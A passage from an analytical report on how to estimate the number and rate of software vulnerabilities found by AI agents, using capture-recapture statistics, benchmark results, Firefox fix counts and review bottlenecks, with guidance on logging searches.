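in exactly one run: *Q*₁ = *N* × *n* × *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

in exactly two runs: *Q*₂ = *N* × ½*n*(*n* − 1) × *p*²(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 2)

Dividing *Q*₁² by 2*Q*₂ removes *p*² and leaves the first line multiplied by *n* ÷ (*n* − 1). The number of unseen findings is therefore

unseen = ((*n* − 1) ÷ *n*) × *Q*₁² ÷ (2*Q*₂)

With two runs of equal size, this gives the same answer as the Lincoln-Petersen formula for two searches.

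Like the removal method, the formula underestimates the total when some findings are harder to reach than others, so Böhme describes the result as a lower bound. It is a good estimate of the total only if the rarest findings are about equally rare.

Wu and colleagues estimate a total of about 302 for Pillow, which implies that about 23 findings appeared in exactly two runs:

243 + 0.9 × 55² ÷ (2 × 23) ≈ 302

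By this estimate, the ten runs had found about 80% of what the agent could report. But the study's averages for smaller numbers of runs show how far the estimate can rise as runs accumulate:

| Runs | Distinct findings so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 166 | 176 |
| 3 | 184 | 207 |
| 10 | 243 | 302 |

An operator who stopped after two runs would have expected about ten more findings, but the next eight runs added 77. The figure of 302 may be too low for the same reason.

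Short forecasts are safer. If *U* is the estimated number of unseen findings, Böhme gives this formula for how many of them *m* further runs would add:

new findings = *U* × [1 − (1 − *Q*₁ ÷ (*nU* + *Q*₁))^*m*]

Using the averages for three Pillow runs, this method predicts about 200 findings after five runs, close to the actual 208. Using the figures for all ten runs, it predicts that another ten would add about 35 findings. Ecologists usually avoid forecasting for more than double the original effort.

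These formulas assume that the chance of each finding stays the same from run to run. Böhme's fuzzer broke this assumption because it used its earlier discoveries to choose new inputs. Chao's method estimated a total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours, when the fuzzer had found 4,944, and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and very few new ones were appearing. An agent avoids this problem if it starts each run afresh, without notes from earlier ones.

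### What repetition cannot reach

Running an agent repeatedly doesn't reveal vulnerabilities that the agent can't find. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzing, where estimates from a fuzzer cover only the inputs it can generate.

The Pillow experiment shows how large this limitation can be for an agent. After the release of the version that Wu and colleagues tested, people disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities that it contained. The agent lost most of them before the model had judged any code:

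| Stage | Vulnerabilities remaining |
|---|---|
| Disclosed later | 21 |
| On the agent's first list of places to check | 7 |
| Still there after automatic filtering | 5 |
| Reported in at least one of the ten runs | 4 |
| Reported in a typical single run | 1 |

For eight of the 14 that never made the first list, the agent had no rule for that type of flaw.

Repeated runs raised the number found from one to four among the five vulnerabilities that the model judged. But even an unlimited number of runs could not have found more than five of the 21, or 24%. The ten runs had found about 80% of what the agent could report but only 19% of the vulnerabilities that people later disclosed. Good-Turing and Chao estimates measure only what a particular agent can reach, not what else is in the code.

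Changing the model made little difference to what was found when the list of locations to check stayed the same. The researchers gave the 8,115 locations to GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The ten gpt-5-mini runs had already found 97–99% of what each of these models reported.

In another test, adding other agents helped more than adding a second model. The test used an old version of the wolfSSL encryption library with 64 vulnerabilities that its developers later fixed. BugStone-E2E found 33 with gpt-5-mini, and adding a run with Kimi-K2.5 raised this to 35. Three agents from other companies found another eight, bringing the total to 43. Those agents also used different models, so their harnesses may not account for the whole gain. The scoring was also fairly loose, because a finding counted if it named the right file and function.

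None of the agents found the other 21. Four of these were in assembly code or a header file that the agents could not read, so more runs would not have found them.

### Repeating one model or using several

An operator with a budget for four runs could run the best model four times or four models once each. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *HoF-Bench*, using 95 published vulnerabilities that their company, AISLE, had found with its own AI system in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. They ran each of ten small or inexpensive models four times and told the models which files to examine. A finding counted only if it correctly identified the code path, cause, attack condition and impact.

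On average, one run found 68% of the vulnerabilities that four runs of the same model found. The other three runs added roughly 12 to 20 vulnerabilities per model. Some vulnerabilities were nearly certain to turn up and others rarely did. Of the vulnerabilities a model found at least once, 38% appeared in all four runs. Only about a fifth would have done so if the model had been equally likely to find each one.

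Running different models found slightly more vulnerabilities than repeating the best one. Four runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities, while one run from each of the four leading models found 68 on average. The gap is small, and the researchers call this comparison exploratory. The savings were clearer, as twelve runs divided among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while the four Luna runs cost $128.

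Using more models helped here but not with Pillow, probably because the HoF-Bench models read whole files and selected which code to flag as suspicious, while the Pillow models could only accept or reject locations that other software had picked.

When the models also received a short briefing on the code, 21 of the vulnerabilities were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Nine of those 11 were in C code. Combining all the runs, with and without the briefing, raised the total found to 85.

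The result of 85 out of 95 is a poor guide to the share of all vulnerabilities that agents can find. An AI system had already found every flaw in the benchmark, so the benchmark leaves out flaws that AI tends to miss. The models were also told which files to read, and some may have been trained on the published CVEs.

### Whether one-off findings are real

All these estimates depend heavily on findings that appear only once, which may also be the least reliable. A false finding often depends on the model making a particular mistake, which may not recur in the next run, while a real flaw remains in the code and can be found again.

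Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. They work at Snyk, a security company that sells a conventional code scanner. They had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude examine ten small JavaScript applications five times each and compared the results with the scanner's 44 findings. When Claude found something the scanner had also found, it usually found it in every run. Of 158 such matches, counted separately for each configuration, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs.

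Claude's other findings were much less stable:

| Runs containing the finding | Findings that the scanner didn't have |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 23 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 22 |

Half of these 161 findings appeared only once. Chao's formula gives an estimate of 107 more that had not yet appeared, even though the applications are tiny. An operator who treated all these reports as vulnerabilities would conclude the search was far from finished.

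The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers matched the two groups differently. Claude got credit for a scanner finding if it named the right type of flaw anywhere in the application. The other findings counted as repeats only if the type, file and line all matched, so the same flaw reported one line away counted as a new finding.

A finding can be real even if the scanner didn't report it. In one application, Claude reported a database query that an attacker could manipulate in all 25 runs, and the researchers think their scanner had missed a real flaw. In another, Claude reported a similar problem in all 25 runs, but the report was clearly false because the "database" function only printed the query and returned an empty list. A model can make the same mistake in every run, so repetition doesn't prove that a finding is real.

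Paina and colleagues saw a similar long tail of rare findings in PROBE, their benchmark of bugs that maintainers later fixed. Ten GPT-5.6 Luna runs produced 7,472 distinct findings, 5,689 of them in the first five runs. The next five runs added about 360 each, or 14% of each run's output. That share is more than three times the Good-Turing figure for Pillow.

A model in which every finding is equally likely would put the total at 7,577, just above the number already found. The best-fitting statistical model has no upper limit. Paina and colleagues point out that a program contains a finite number of bugs, so endless new findings would eventually have to be mostly false. If a program had 5,000 real bugs and an agent had accumulated 20,000 distinct findings, at least 15,000 of them would be false.

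Ten runs show that a long tail of findings can continue well beyond what a simple model predicts, but they can't show that the supply of vulnerabilities is endless. Missed matches, where two reports of the same vulnerability are counted as different ones, also lengthen the tail.

The findings that recurred most often were more likely to match maintainers' fixes. About 7% of the findings in a typical Luna run matched one, compared with 10.5% of those that appeared in all ten runs. Keeping only repeated findings is therefore a reasonable way to choose what to review first, but it discards real bugs and the one-off findings that Chao's formula needs.

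### Working the Chao estimate on Echo's test

In November 2026, Echo, a supply-chain security company, published a comparison of GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that all three models searched the same versions of three widely used open-source projects with the same harness. They produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker couldn't reach.

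One model alone found 100 of the issues, two models found 20, and all three found just one. Treating each model as a run gives *n* = 3, *Q*₁ = 100 and *Q*₂ = 20:

unseen = (2 ÷ 3) × 100² ÷ (2 × 20) ≈ 167

total = 121 + 167 = 288

People often leave out the factor (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, which here would raise the total to 371. The factor hardly matters with hundreds of runs, but with three it lowers the estimated number of unseen issues by a third.

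The number of issues that all three models found offers a rough check of the estimate. If there were 288 issues and each model had the same one-in-six chance of finding any of them, the three models would have 1.3 issues in common on average. They had one in common, which fits the estimate well but also fits much lower totals, because some of the 121 may be false.

Echo sent the 55 issues rated high or critical to automated testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity. The other 24 may be real flaws that are less serious, but some could be false. The article describes no such testing for the remaining 66. The table shows the effect of removing false findings, assuming that each came from only one model:

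| False findings | Real, found by one model | Real issues found | Unseen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 121 | 167 | 288 |
| 24 | 76 | 97 | 96 | 193 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 42 | 113 |

If 50 of the 121 issues are false, removing them cuts the number of findings by 41% but the estimated total by 61%. Each false finding adds one to the count of issues found and also raises the estimate of unseen issues, because the formula squares *Q*₁. Chao's estimate is a lower bound only if the findings are real. If some are false, it could be well above the true number.

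A single matching error also has a noticeable effect. If two of the one-off findings describe the same flaw, the total drops from 288 to 272.

The formula also assumes that each run is equally productive, which is a problem when the runs use three different models. Mythos had the most validated findings overall. If its odds of finding any given issue were three times those of each other model, there would be 140 unseen issues, fewer than the formula's estimate of 167. As with two searches, differing specialities would raise the estimate further, and a shared preference for easy flaws would lower it.

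The 288 therefore suggests that more searches of these projects would probably find more vulnerabilities, but it isn't a count of how many they contain.

### Why agents agree in PROBE but not in Echo's test

Echo's result seems to contradict PROBE, in which agents agreed with each other far more than with maintainers. The two studies measured different things, which partly explains the discrepancy.

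The three models in Echo's test reported the 121 issues a total of 143 times, or about 48 issues each. Two models shared about eight issues on average, so each model found roughly 16% of what another had found. In PROBE, 57% of the findings in one Luna run also appeared in another, compared with 63% for Muse Spark 1.3. But the PROBE figures come from repeated runs of the same model, which should agree more than different models do.

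PROBE's evidence on different models covers only bugs that maintainers fixed. Other models found such a bug 5% of the time when none of nine Luna runs found it, and 87% of the time when all nine did. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, the rate would have stayed between 12% and 17%. This is strong evidence that some bugs are easy for agents in general, but it doesn't show how often models agree on their thousands of other findings.

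Whether eight shared issues out of 48 is low agreement depends on how many issues there were to find, which nobody knows. If the three projects contained 288, two models choosing at random would share about eight, so there would be no real agreement. If they contained 2,000, random choices would share about one, and eight would be strong agreement. PROBE avoids this problem by using maintainers' fixes for comparison, and even a modest overlap between agents looks high beside a match rate of about 7%.

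The studies also differed in how much of the search the harness controlled:

| Study | What each run received | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow | The same 8,115 locations | One gpt-5-mini run found 72–78% of what each of three other models reported |
| HoF-Bench | The files containing a known flaw | All ten models found 21 of 95 flaws in four runs each |
| PROBE | The same groups of files | 57–63% of one run's findings appeared in another run of the same model |
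| Echo | The same three projects and harness | One model found about 16% of what another found |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, but agreement should be higher when every run has to examine the same code. In PROBE, the harness sent each model through all the source files. A model that can choose which files to read in a large project may never open the one where another model finds a flaw. One of Echo's projects had more than 80,000 lines of code.

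Validation can also hide agreement between models. In one package, three models found the same behaviour. GLM-5.3 rated it critical and Mythos rated it high, but GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented and therefore not a vulnerability. PROBE's agents didn't have to make that decision because PROBE counted ordinary bugs. Echo's removal of false positives may have lowered agreement further if several models had made the same mistake, as Claude did with Snyk's imitation database.

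Echo concludes that attackers and defenders who use different models may see different flaws. This is plausible, but Mitchell mentions no repeated runs of the same model, so chance could explain much of the disagreement. Running each model three times would help separate the two explanations and would cost about $1,065 at Echo's prices. If two Mythos runs also shared only 16% of their findings, the low overlap between models would not be evidence that the models tend to find different flaws.

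## Turning counts into a discovery rate

A discovery rate is usually calculated per unit of calendar time, compute cost, files examined or reviewers' hours. The choice of unit can change how agents rank, even moving one from first to last.

### Choosing a measure of effort

PROBE, the benchmark in which Paina and colleagues matched agents' findings to bugs that maintainers later fixed, allows a clean comparison because every model examined the same 4,468 files. Multiplying an agent's recall by the 2,457 reference bugs gives the number of those bugs it found:

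| | GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high effort | GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched bugs | 511 | 373 | 130 |
| Per 1,000 files | 114 | 84 | 29 |
| Per $100 of compute | 43 | 510 | 1,600 |
| Per 100 findings to review | 6.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Sol found the most vulnerabilities per file, Luna the most per dollar and DeepSeek the most per finding reviewed. The right measure depends on what is scarce. A company that wants to find as many vulnerabilities as possible in one program should compare rates per file, but a team with few reviewers should compare rates per finding reviewed.

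Compute is often the smallest part of the cost. If reviewing a finding costs $10, the total cost per matched bug is about $164 for Sol, $135 for DeepSeek and $156 for Luna. Sol's compute cost per matched bug is nearly 40 times Luna's, but its total cost is only about 5% higher.

Calendar time is the easiest measure to obtain, but also the easiest to misread because an operator can run many copies of an agent at once. Suppose agent A finds one vulnerability per 10 hours of running and agent B finds one per 20 hours. One copy of A finds 2.4 a day, while ten copies of B find 12. B's operator has the higher daily rate, even though A finds twice as many per hour of running.

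The rate of vulnerabilities found per file depends on how the files were chosen. Suppose one agent examines the 100 files in a program that handle untrusted input and finds ten vulnerabilities. Another examines all 1,000 files and finds 30. The first agent's rate is ten per 100 files and the second's is three per 100, even if the second found the same ten vulnerabilities and 20 more in the other 900 files.

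Whether the full harness looks cheaper per matched bug can also depend on the model. When Paina and colleagues asked Luna to examine each whole project in a single session, it found about 22 of the reference bugs for roughly $1, or 5 cents each. With the full harness, which split the projects into 740 jobs, Luna, now at medium effort, found 187 for $15, or 8 cents each. For Claude Sonnet 5, the full harness cut the cost per matched bug from about $6.40 to $2.20.

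### What more compute buys

The number of bugs found per dollar also falls as a search goes deeper. Paina and colleagues ran Luna at four effort settings. Recall rose from 5.3% to 17.3% as the cost rose from $8 to $131, so Luna found just over three times as many bugs for about 16 times the money.

| Effort | Cost | Matched bugs | Average cost per matched bug | Cost per additional matched bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
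| Low | $8 | 130 | $0.06 | |
| Medium | $15 | 187 | $0.08 | $0.12 |
| High | $55 | 319 | $0.17 | $0.30 |
| Extra high | $131 | 425 | $0.31 | $0.72 |

The last column divides the extra cost of each setting by the number of extra bugs found. For example, moving from high to extra high effort cost another $76 and found another 106 bugs, or 72 cents each. The overall average of 31 cents per bug underestimates the cost of these extra bugs by more than half. An operator with limited compute would find more bugs by searching similar unsearched code at low effort, if there is any, than by raising the effort on the first program.

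Reviewing, however, stays about equally productive as effort increases. Luna matched 6.4 to 6.7 bugs per 100 findings at every setting. At $10 per review, the total cost per matched bug is about $156 at both the lowest and the highest setting, so an operator who pays for reviews has little reason to prefer low effort.

Repeating a search also raises the cost of each new bug. One run of Muse Spark 1.3 cost $164 and found about 391 of the reference bugs. Five runs together cost about $820 and found 656. The first run cost 42 cents per matched bug, while the other four cost nearly $2.50 for each bug they added.

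A comparison between agents should therefore fix either the budget or the number of bugs found. At medium effort, Sol found more than twice as many of the reference bugs as Luna, but it cost $678. Luna at extra-high effort found slightly more than Sol did at medium effort, for $131.

All these costs are per bug that maintainers later fixed. The cost per real bug is much lower, because most of the unmatched findings were also real. PROBE also covers ordinary bugs, so an analyst can use its method, but not its prices, to estimate the cost of finding a vulnerability.

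### Firefox's 423 fixes in April

Mozilla's Firefox record is the best-known case of a sudden rise in the rate. Security.NL's *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken* gives a total of 258 vulnerabilities fixed in 2025, or 21.5 a month. Mozilla's own figures are between 20 and 30 in each month of that year, then 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. These figures count bugs, not the CVEs that Mozilla used to bundle them into.

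Mozilla divides the April total by finder. It says only that the last 111 internal finds split roughly into thirds, so three of these numbers are approximate:

| How the bug was found | Fixed in April |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced with Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | About 37 |
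| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla's agents therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or 82%, and Mythos Preview alone found about 308. The agents' total for this one month exceeds the number of vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

The other bugs, about 78, are more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Mozilla had noticed a significant rise in outside reports, and some of those reporters probably used AI. Subtracting the 2025 monthly average from 423 would give about 400, which overstates what Mozilla's agents found.

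Several things changed between 2025 and April 2026:

- The model: In 2026 Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 and then Mythos Preview, both far more capable than the models in its earlier experiments.
- The harness: Mozilla built a new one on top of its fuzzing system. It ran many jobs in parallel, and each job could create and run test cases.
- The staff: More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the team had been working "around the clock" since February.
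- The targets: Mozilla began with ways of escaping the sandbox that confines web pages, and chose files using human judgement and automated signals.
- The timing of releases: The monthly figures count fixes when they ship, which may be weeks after the discovery.

The last two of these changes make it hard to infer a discovery rate from April's fix count. If Mozilla had found many of the bugs in March but shipped the fixes in April, April's count would overstate that month's discoveries and March's would understate them. Averaging February to April gives about 184 fixes a month, between eight and nine times the 2025 average, while April alone is almost 20 times that average. Similarly, with fewer engineers, Mozilla would have shipped some of the fixes in May instead, even though the agents had found the same bugs.

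The series is good evidence that Mozilla fixed far more security bugs after it adopted agents, and that agents found most of them. It doesn't show how many bugs the agents found per day or per dollar, because Mozilla hasn't published how long the searches ran or what they cost.

### Why 271 to 22 is not a ratio of ability

An earlier search of Firefox seems to offer a direct comparison between two models. In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Opus 4.6 to search the browser, starting with its JavaScript engine. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), they sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 security bugs, 14 of them high severity, and 90 other bugs.

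In May, Anthropic pointed out that the 271 bugs from Mythos Preview were more than ten times what Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. That earlier total was 22, so the ratio is about 12. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, compared with 14 of the 22. That ratio is about 13, so severity doesn't explain the difference.

But the two searches also differed in effort. Suppose both models find one security bug per ten hours of running. If the first search used 220 hours and the second used 2,710, they would find 22 and 271 bugs, even though the models are equally good. Nobody has published the real hours, so effort could explain the whole difference.

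Mythos Preview found more bugs per day than Opus 4.6, but parallel running could account for some or all of the difference. Opus 4.6 found 22 security bugs in two weeks, or about 1.6 a day. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview to search open-source software in February, and Firefox 150 came out in April, so the second search lasted three months at most. If it took the full three months, its 271 bugs would be about three a day, nearly twice the earlier rate. If it took two weeks, they would be about 19 a day.

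The searches also used different harnesses. Anthropic's team ran the first, and Mozilla ran the second with a system it had already tuned with Opus 4.6. The tuned system may have helped Mythos Preview considerably.

The ratio could also understate the difference in ability, because Mythos Preview searched later and had fewer easy bugs left to find. Mozilla had fixed the 22 bugs before Firefox 150 and had found more in its own work with Opus 4.6.

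A fair test would run both models in the same harness, on the same old version of Firefox, with the same budget. Mozilla says that swapping models in its system is trivial, so such a test should be feasible. Until someone runs it, the ratio of 12 compares two whole projects rather than just the models. Several of Anthropic's partners also reported that their rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold, but those rates call for the same caution because Anthropic doesn't say how much effort went into them.

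### A misleading rate from the dashboard

Anthropic's dashboard showed 23,019 candidates on 22 May, 26,153 on 26 August and 37,966 on 2 November. Dividing each increase by the number of days gives about 33 new candidates a day in the first period and 174 in the second.

| Average per day | 22 May to 26 August (96 days) | 26 August to 2 November (68 days) |
|---|---|---|
| New candidates | 33 | 174 |
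| Reviewed by outside firms | 32 | 20 |
| Confirmed valid | 30 | 21 |

The fivefold rise in the first row may not mean that the agents became faster in the autumn. Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview began in February and had reached 23,019 candidates by 22 May, which is more than 200 a day. If the row reflected the agents' actual speed, their rate would have fallen by more than four-fifths after May and then recovered, for no obvious reason.

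A mailing-list post of 23 May confirms the first date by quoting Anthropic's page as current on 22 May. The total of 26,153 candidates almost certainly comes from Anthropic's update of 26 August, because Garrity, who reported it, also gives counts of fixed and withdrawn findings that match the ones EconoTimes gives for that update. Garrity published the total in an article on 8 September and used that date for it again in November. Using 8 September would change the two rates to 29 and 215 a day.

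Anthropic updates the figures in infrequent batches, so an increase may appear some time after the agents found the candidates. Between updates, on 8 October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidates, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If that figure was current and the exact total was below 30,000, the total grew by 66 to 89 a day before 8 October and by about 320 to 360 a day afterwards. The faster growth could reflect a burst of searching or a large batch of late entries.

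The count also came to cover more models. In May, Anthropic described its statistics as covering bugs found by Mythos Preview. By November, it was also counting candidates from other Mythos-class models and other Claude models. The November page covers discoveries from 1 November 2025 onwards, three months before the search with Mythos Preview began, so some of the candidates added since May may be older finds by other models.

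Averaging over the whole year smooths out the batches and gives about 104 candidates a day, from a total of 37,966. But this average still mixes different models, and Anthropic hasn't published the hours, tokens or files behind it. The totals measure how fast Anthropic's list grew, which matters to the people who must review it, but not how fast any one agent finds vulnerabilities.

### How reviewing limits the observed rate

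The number of candidates rose, but the number of findings the firms confirmed fell by almost 30%, from about 30 a day in the first period to 21 in the second. The second figure is only approximate, because some of those confirmations must have come from changes to earlier records. Even so, whether the programme sped up or slowed down depends on which stage an analyst counts.

Slower reviewing explains most of the fall. The firms completed about 32 reviews a day in the first period and 20 in the second. At the slower pace, they would need more than four years to review the 31,590 candidates still waiting in November.

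Once reviewers have more candidates than they can check, a faster agent no longer increases the number of vulnerabilities confirmed per day. Suppose reviewers can check 20 candidates a day. Agent A produces 40 a day, of which 60% are real, and agent B produces 400 a day, of which 30% are real. If reviewers pick candidates at random and recognize every real one, they will confirm an average of 12 vulnerabilities a day from agent A and 6 from agent B.

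| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per day | 40 | 400 |
| Real findings per day | 24 | 120 |
| Reviewed per day | 20 | 20 |
| Confirmed per day | 12 | 6 |

Agent B finds five times as many real flaws as agent A, but has half as many confirmed flaws in the record. An analyst can estimate how many real flaws each agent found by having reviewers check a random sample of its candidates, then multiplying the share that are real by the total number of candidates. The analyst should also date each confirmed flaw to the day the agent found it, rather than the day a reviewer confirmed it. Otherwise, hiring more reviewers in October would make the agent appear to improve that month.

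An operator can also remove the limit by skipping its own reviews. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings to maintainers unchecked. The quality may still be high. Professional testers assessed 97 severe findings from an early version and judged 85 suitable for disclosure, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. But maintainers still have to read every report. If Anthropic counted only its own reviewers' hours, its rate per hour would rise even though total reviewing had not fallen.

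### Old code and new code

The discovery rate from a program's first scan is a poor forecast of later rates, because the first scan searches all the code that developers have written over many years, while later scans find mainly vulnerabilities that are new or that earlier scans missed.

Suppose a program contains 500 vulnerabilities that an agent can find, and developers add ten more each month. The agent scans the program monthly, each time finding 60% of those present, and maintainers fix the ones it finds before the next scan.

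| Month | Present | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 |
| 2 | 210 | 126 |
| 3 | 94 | 56 |
| 4 | 48 | 29 |
| 6 | 22 | 13 |
| 12 | 17 | 10 |

The agent finds about 600 vulnerabilities in the year, not the 3,600 obtained by multiplying the first month's count by 12. By the end of the year, it finds ten a month, the same number that developers add. An agent that found 90% in each scan would also end up at ten a month. The steady rate depends on how many vulnerabilities developers add that the agent can find, so it is a poor measure of how quickly the agent finds them.

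OSS Scanner first sends each project a bundle of reports from an initial scan, then runs later scans to look for new vulnerabilities and ones that the agent missed. An operator of such a service should report the two stages separately, because if it enrols many new projects each month, its total can keep rising while the discovery rate in every enrolled project falls.

Firefox doesn't yet seem to have reached a low, steady rate of discovery. Firefox 159 came out on 27 October, two weeks after the previous version, with fixes for 167 CVEs. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) attributes 102 of them to Mozilla's team, 41 to OpenAI and 24 to independent researchers.

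This figure can't be compared with earlier CVE counts. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. Firefox has also released more often since September, so each release covers less time. The April bug count is a more reasonable comparison. The 167 bugs work out to about 12 a day over two weeks, against 14 a day in April and fewer than one a day in 2025. A single release may be unusual, but this one shows no return to the 2025 rate.

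One reason may be that each new model can find flaws that earlier ones couldn't, which creates a new backlog. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported on flaws found by another company's model. Some of the 81 may have been in the code when Mythos Preview searched it, and developers may have added others since. Telling them apart requires the date each flaw entered the code.

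In the spring, Mozilla intended to have agents scan each patch as developers added it, which would measure the steady rate directly. The natural measure of effort would then be the number of patches or changed lines, and a rate such as two vulnerabilities per 1,000 patches would be easier to compare over time than a monthly total.

### What a log must record

Most of these problems come from missing records, and an operator can avoid them by keeping a log of every search from the start.

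| What to record | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Start and end times, and the number of copies running | Mistaking parallel running for a faster agent |
| Model, harness version, instructions and effort setting | Crediting the model with an improvement in the harness |
| Code version, how people chose the files, and which files the agent opened | Applying a rate from risky files to the whole program |
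| Tokens and cost, including failed runs | Understating the cost per vulnerability |
| When the agent first reported each candidate | Dating discoveries by a later batch update |
| Each verdict, its date and the reviewer's hours | Mistaking a shortage of reviewers for a slow agent |
| When each flaw entered the code | Mixing the old backlog with new flaws |

The log should also include every search that found nothing. Suppose agent A makes 100 searches at $50 each and finds one vulnerability in each of ten searches. Agent B makes 100 searches at $100 each and finds one in each of 40. If the log includes only successful searches, A seems to cost $50 per vulnerability and B $100. With every search included, A costs $500 per vulnerability and B costs $250.

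Such gaps can arise easily. Each of Mozilla's parallel jobs searched for bugs in one target file and wrote its findings to shared storage. An analyst couldn't tell from those findings alone how many jobs ended without finding a bug, and would also need the list of jobs.

Records of failed searches can also show which defences work. Mozilla saw many attempts in its harness logs to escape the sandbox by tampering with basic JavaScript objects in the browser's privileged process. They failed because Mozilla had already frozen those objects by default. A list of findings would leave out these attempts, so readers couldn't tell whether the agents had tried and failed or had never tried.

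Even an empty result can support a numerical estimate if the log includes the number of searches. If an agent searches 60 randomly chosen files and finds nothing, the share of files in which a similar search would find something is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. After six empty searches, the share could be as high as 39%.

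## Estimating what would have been found without the agent

An agent's net yield is the number of vulnerabilities it finds that nobody else would have found within a stated time. Even a complete log is not enough to calculate it, because an analyst would also need to know when someone else would have found each vulnerability if the agent had not run.

Suppose an agent finds three flaws on 1 March. Without it, a researcher would have found one of them on 20 March, a fuzzer would have found another in November, and nobody would ever have found the third. The agent's net yield is three after a week, two after a month and one after a year.

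Real records contain none of these later dates. The first person to report a flaw usually gets the credit, so the records don't show a researcher who was days away from finding it. Once the maintainer fixes the flaw, the fuzzer that would have hit it in November can no longer find it in the current code. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) point out in *Taking Stock* that people also have little reason to report a flaw that is already public.

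An estimate should also state which other searches would have continued without the agent. A company deciding whether to keep paying for one agent should assume that everyone else's agents keep running, while someone studying AI's effect on software security might assume that no agents exist. These assumptions can lead to very different estimates. If two agents find the same flaw in the same week, and no person would have found it, the flaw is part of what the two contribute together but not part of either agent's net yield, so adding up their net yields would miss it.

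### AISLE's credit for twelve OpenSSL vulnerabilities

On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project published twelve vulnerabilities in its encryption library. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits all twelve to researchers from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE's statement that it was also credited with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025.

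These credits are strong evidence of yield because OpenSSL's maintainers accepted all twelve as vulnerabilities, rating one high, one moderate and ten low. AISLE reports six more findings that the maintainers fixed before the faulty code reached a release.

But 12 out of 12 doesn't mean that the system found every flaw in OpenSSL. It is a share of the flaws in one release, so it depends on how many flaws other people reported. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, gives the company's counts for three releases in a row:

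| Release | Vulnerabilities | Credited to AISLE | Credited only to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

If other people had reported four more flaws in time for the January release, AISLE's share would have been 75%, even though its findings would have been the same.

The share also doesn't show that others would have missed the twelve flaws. OpenSSL credits one of them, CVE-2025-11187, to both AISLE and Hamza, a researcher at Metadust. The entry doesn't make clear whether they worked together. If Hamza found the flaw independently, AISLE's net yield at the time of the release was at most 11. That would be an overlap of one in twelve, or 8%, but with so few flaws the underlying rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 38%.

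The January fixes ended everyone else's chance to report the other eleven flaws. AISLE began its search in August 2025 and reported these flaws during the autumn and winter, so other people had at most a few months to report them too.

### How often people find the same flaw

Studies from before AI agents offer a starting point for estimating how often someone else would have found a flaw. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had no direct observations of rediscovery and inferred it from the pace of discovery. If a program has a fixed stock of flaws, people should find fewer as the stock runs down, and the speed of that decline shows how likely they are to find any particular flaw. Rescorla fitted a curve to 1,391 published vulnerabilities, which gives

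chance of discovery within *t* months = 1 − e^(−*t*/48.6)

For 12 months, this is about 22%. Rescorla considered it an overestimate, because he had deliberately chosen several assumptions that favoured a fast decline. The data were also consistent with no decline, which would mean that the stock of flaws is practically unlimited and the chance that someone else finds the same one is close to zero.

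Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, disputed that last possibility by looking for vulnerabilities that more than one person had reported. Microsoft named the finders of 182 vulnerabilities that it announced between 2002 and 2004. Of these, 14 (7.7%) had each been found independently by two or three people. Ozment checked this by reading the finders' published reports or asking them. The second report arrived nine days after the first in one case and about 15 months after it in another.

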